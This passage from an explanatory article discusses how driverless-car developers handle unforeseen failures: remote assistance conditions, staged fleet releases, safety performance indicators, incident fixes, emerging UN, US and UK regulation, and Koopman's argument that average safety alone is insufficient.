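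- **The car asks for help.** A car that misreads an unfamiliar scene with high confidence sends no request.
- **The assistant understands the scene.** A live image may not be enough. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or there may be something under its wheels, so the assistant may need to review what happened earlier.
- **The assistant has enough time and control.** Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may not allow anyone to move the car remotely.
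- **The assistant decides correctly.** A car that is told a red light is green has little chance of discovering the mistake before it enters the intersection.

If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, remote assistance would work in 81% of cases. Assistance also depends on the safe stop because of the third condition. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 220 metres in 20 seconds, so an assistant can rarely help unless the car is already stationary or can wait safely.

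Koopman says that every robotaxi incident in the news comes from a breach of one of the four conditions. This is almost true by definition, since any error the software makes without asking for help breaches the first. The other three are more useful for diagnosis. A Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus in January 2026 after it asked for help and the assistant gave the wrong answer. During the San Francisco power cut, so many cars asked for help at once that the assistants had too little time. Koopman recommends planning for such surges, and training, qualifying and monitoring the assistants as safety-critical workers.

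### Staged release

A company can also limit the harm from an unlisted failure by releasing a system gradually. With self-driving cars, it might begin with safety drivers aboard, then run a few dozen empty cars on selected streets, and add cars and districts only after each stage has gone well.

Suppose a new vehicle has an unlisted defect that injures someone once per million miles, and the company needs ten days after the first injury to withdraw it. If each car drives 200 miles a day:

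| | 50 cars | 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per day | 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Average wait for the first injury | 100 days | Under two days |
| Further injuries expected before withdrawal | 0.1 | 6 |

With either fleet, the first injury comes after about a million miles on average, but the smaller fleet gives the company time to react before many more people are hurt. If the company expanded after 200,000 miles, there would be an 82% chance that the defect had not yet injured anyone.

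Software updates can also go out in stages, starting with a few per cent of the cars. The first stage has to last long enough and include the right conditions to reveal failures. Waymo's first known school bus failure came more than a month after the release that caused it, so a two-week trial would probably have revealed nothing. In a July trial, the cars would have encountered hardly any school buses.

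Gradual expansion will matter more as fleets grow, because a defect too rare to appear in today's fleets could occur every week in much larger ones. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites the International Energy Agency's count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, and its forecast of 700,000 to three million worldwide by 2035.

### Safety performance indicators

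A safety case rests on assumptions, for example that a sensor misses no more than a certain share of pedestrians. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement that shows whether such an assumption still holds. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) explains how the standard UL 4600 uses these indicators. Some indicators count near misses and traffic violations, which tend to precede worse events. Others reveal faults that would go unnoticed because a backup compensates for them. A car with two computers may drive normally all day while one of them fails every ten minutes. If the safety case assumed one failure a year, both computers will fail at the same time much sooner than calculated.

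Engineers can also use indicators to detect errors without a record of the correct answers. If three kinds of sensor vote on whether an object is present, engineers can count how often each one is outvoted. A sensor that is repeatedly outvoted on the same kind of object probably has a blind spot, even if the car has behaved safely every time.

The same source warns that a fallback assumed to work 99% of the time might in fact work only 90% of the time. If a car needs its fallback once every 10,000 miles, the assumed rate means one failed fallback per million miles, while the real one means ten. An indicator for this could look as follows:

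- Claim in the safety case: at least 99% of safe stops end with the car in a safe place.
- Indicator: the number of failed stops in each block of 200.
- Threshold: six failures, which trigger an investigation and a restriction on where the cars may drive.

| True success rate | Expected failures in 200 stops | Chance of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 1.6% |
| 97% | 6 | 56% |
| 90% | 20 | Over 99.9% |

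At one stop per 10,000 miles, a block of 200 stops requires two million miles of driving. Waymo's fleet drove that far in a week in autumn 2025, and at that pace the company would get a false alarm about once every 14 months. Twenty test cars each driving 200 miles a day would need 500 days to complete one block, so the indicator is far more useful after release than before it.

The indicator counts failed attempts to stop in a safe place, whatever the cause, so it can reveal a failure nobody listed. But someone has to define "a safe place", and if the definition covers only the safety of the car and its passengers, a stop that blocks a fire engine would count as safe. The indicator also misses every case in which the car should have stopped but didn't try.

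Diaz and Woon (2022), in *DRSPI*, propose calculating indicators in the car while it drives and linking each one to an action that restores safety. For instance, if the car keeps changing how it classifies objects, it could slow down and leave larger gaps. Combining an indicator with a runtime monitor in this way lets the car respond within seconds, although engineers still have to choose in advance which claims to measure.

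### From incident to fix

Suppose a driverless taxi drives over a firefighter's hose. The company must first notice, which can be hard if the passengers feel only a small bump and nobody complains. Engineers then need the recorded sensor data to find out whether the software missed the hose or detected it and drove on.

The narrow fix is to train the software to recognise hoses. A better fix is to correct the assumption that failed, perhaps that anything low and flat is safe to drive over. The same assumption would be dangerous with a fallen power cable, and engineers can address that risk before a taxi hits one. They can keep taxis away from fire scenes while they work on the fix, test it on many objects besides hoses, and then count how often taxis drive over something the software couldn't identify. They should also correct the hazard analysis, or the next version may contain the same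 assumption.

Every step can fail, and a company can go through the whole process several times without solving the problem, as Waymo did with its repeated fixes for closed freeway lanes. Koopman wants companies to act the first time they see an edge case instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story. Acting early is safer and costs less, but only for companies that investigate surprises even when they cause no harm.

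### What standards and regulators require

None of the main rules requires a developer to show that no unknown failures remain, because that is impossible to show. Under ISO 21448, a developer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of injuries, and sets testing targets from it. Before release, the developer must argue that the residual risk, including the risk from unknown scenarios, meets the criterion, and must plan how to monitor the system in use. UL 4600 requires a safety case with indicators that can show that the case is wrong.

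Regulators have moved in the same direction. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require both performance tests and documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, provide evidence that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, store safety-relevant data and monitor performance after release.

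*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". According to the forum's March 2026 report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. An amendment proposed in June, also on that site, would require manufacturers to describe how each feature responds to failures, for example with a fallback or a backup of a different design, and to list the limitations of their simulators.

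The rules were not yet in force in November 2026. They exist in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United Nations (2026) received that version on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless enough members object within six months of the official notice. The forum's officials expect it to take effect in January 2027. The United States, China and Canada voted for the other version, under a 1998 agreement that does not require members to accept each other's approvals, and each still has to decide whether to write it into its own law.

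The United States has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and its federal regulator intervenes mainly through investigations and recalls. The regulator needs an identifiable defect to act, so, as Koopman points out, a car that crashes more than others for no specific reason can stay on sale. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an October 2026 NHTSA paper with possible chapters on remote assistance, construction zones and safety cases, but the paper was submitted for discussion and is not a rule. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government said in 2025 that it planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

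The UN rules use almost the same comparison. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the requirement to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The guidance leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the phrase, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says no single approach is presumed better. Two companies could therefore both meet the requirement while measuring different things.

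### Whether "safer than average" is enough

Many people in the industry argue that driverless cars should be on the road once they are safer than human drivers on average, because waiting longer means more deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars replaced all the others and were just 10% safer, each year of delay would mean about 4,000 more deaths. In a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves simulated many possible futures and found that releasing driverless cars when they were slightly safer than the average driver nearly always saved more lives than waiting until they were almost perfect.

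Koopman accepts that driverless cars should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but he considers this only the first of several requirements. He imagines a country where driverless cars cut road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that the public would not accept it, even with 30,000 fewer deaths.

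Someone who judges safety by average deaths could reply that this predicts how people would react but doesn't show that they would be right, since banning the cars would save the 10,000 children but kill 40,000 other people. Koopman's stronger argument is about who bears the risk. In another of his examples, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall by nearly half, but the pedestrians now in more danger can't afford the ride and never agreed to the added risk.

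He proposes minimum requirements, all of which a car must meet. Besides average safety, they include avoiding crashes that a competent professional driver would avoid, not shifting risk onto any identifiable group, and obeying traffic laws unless there is a good reason not to. A good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another, which rules out his school crossing example. But if meeting the last requirement delays a life-saving car by two years, people will die in those years whom the car would have saved, and he doesn't estimate how many.

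How much that matters depends largely on how quickly companies can fix a known pattern of failures. Stricter requirements delay release only briefly if a fix takes a few weeks. If it takes years, people who would judge the car by its average performance have a much better case for releasing it in the meantime, perhaps with limits on where it can go.
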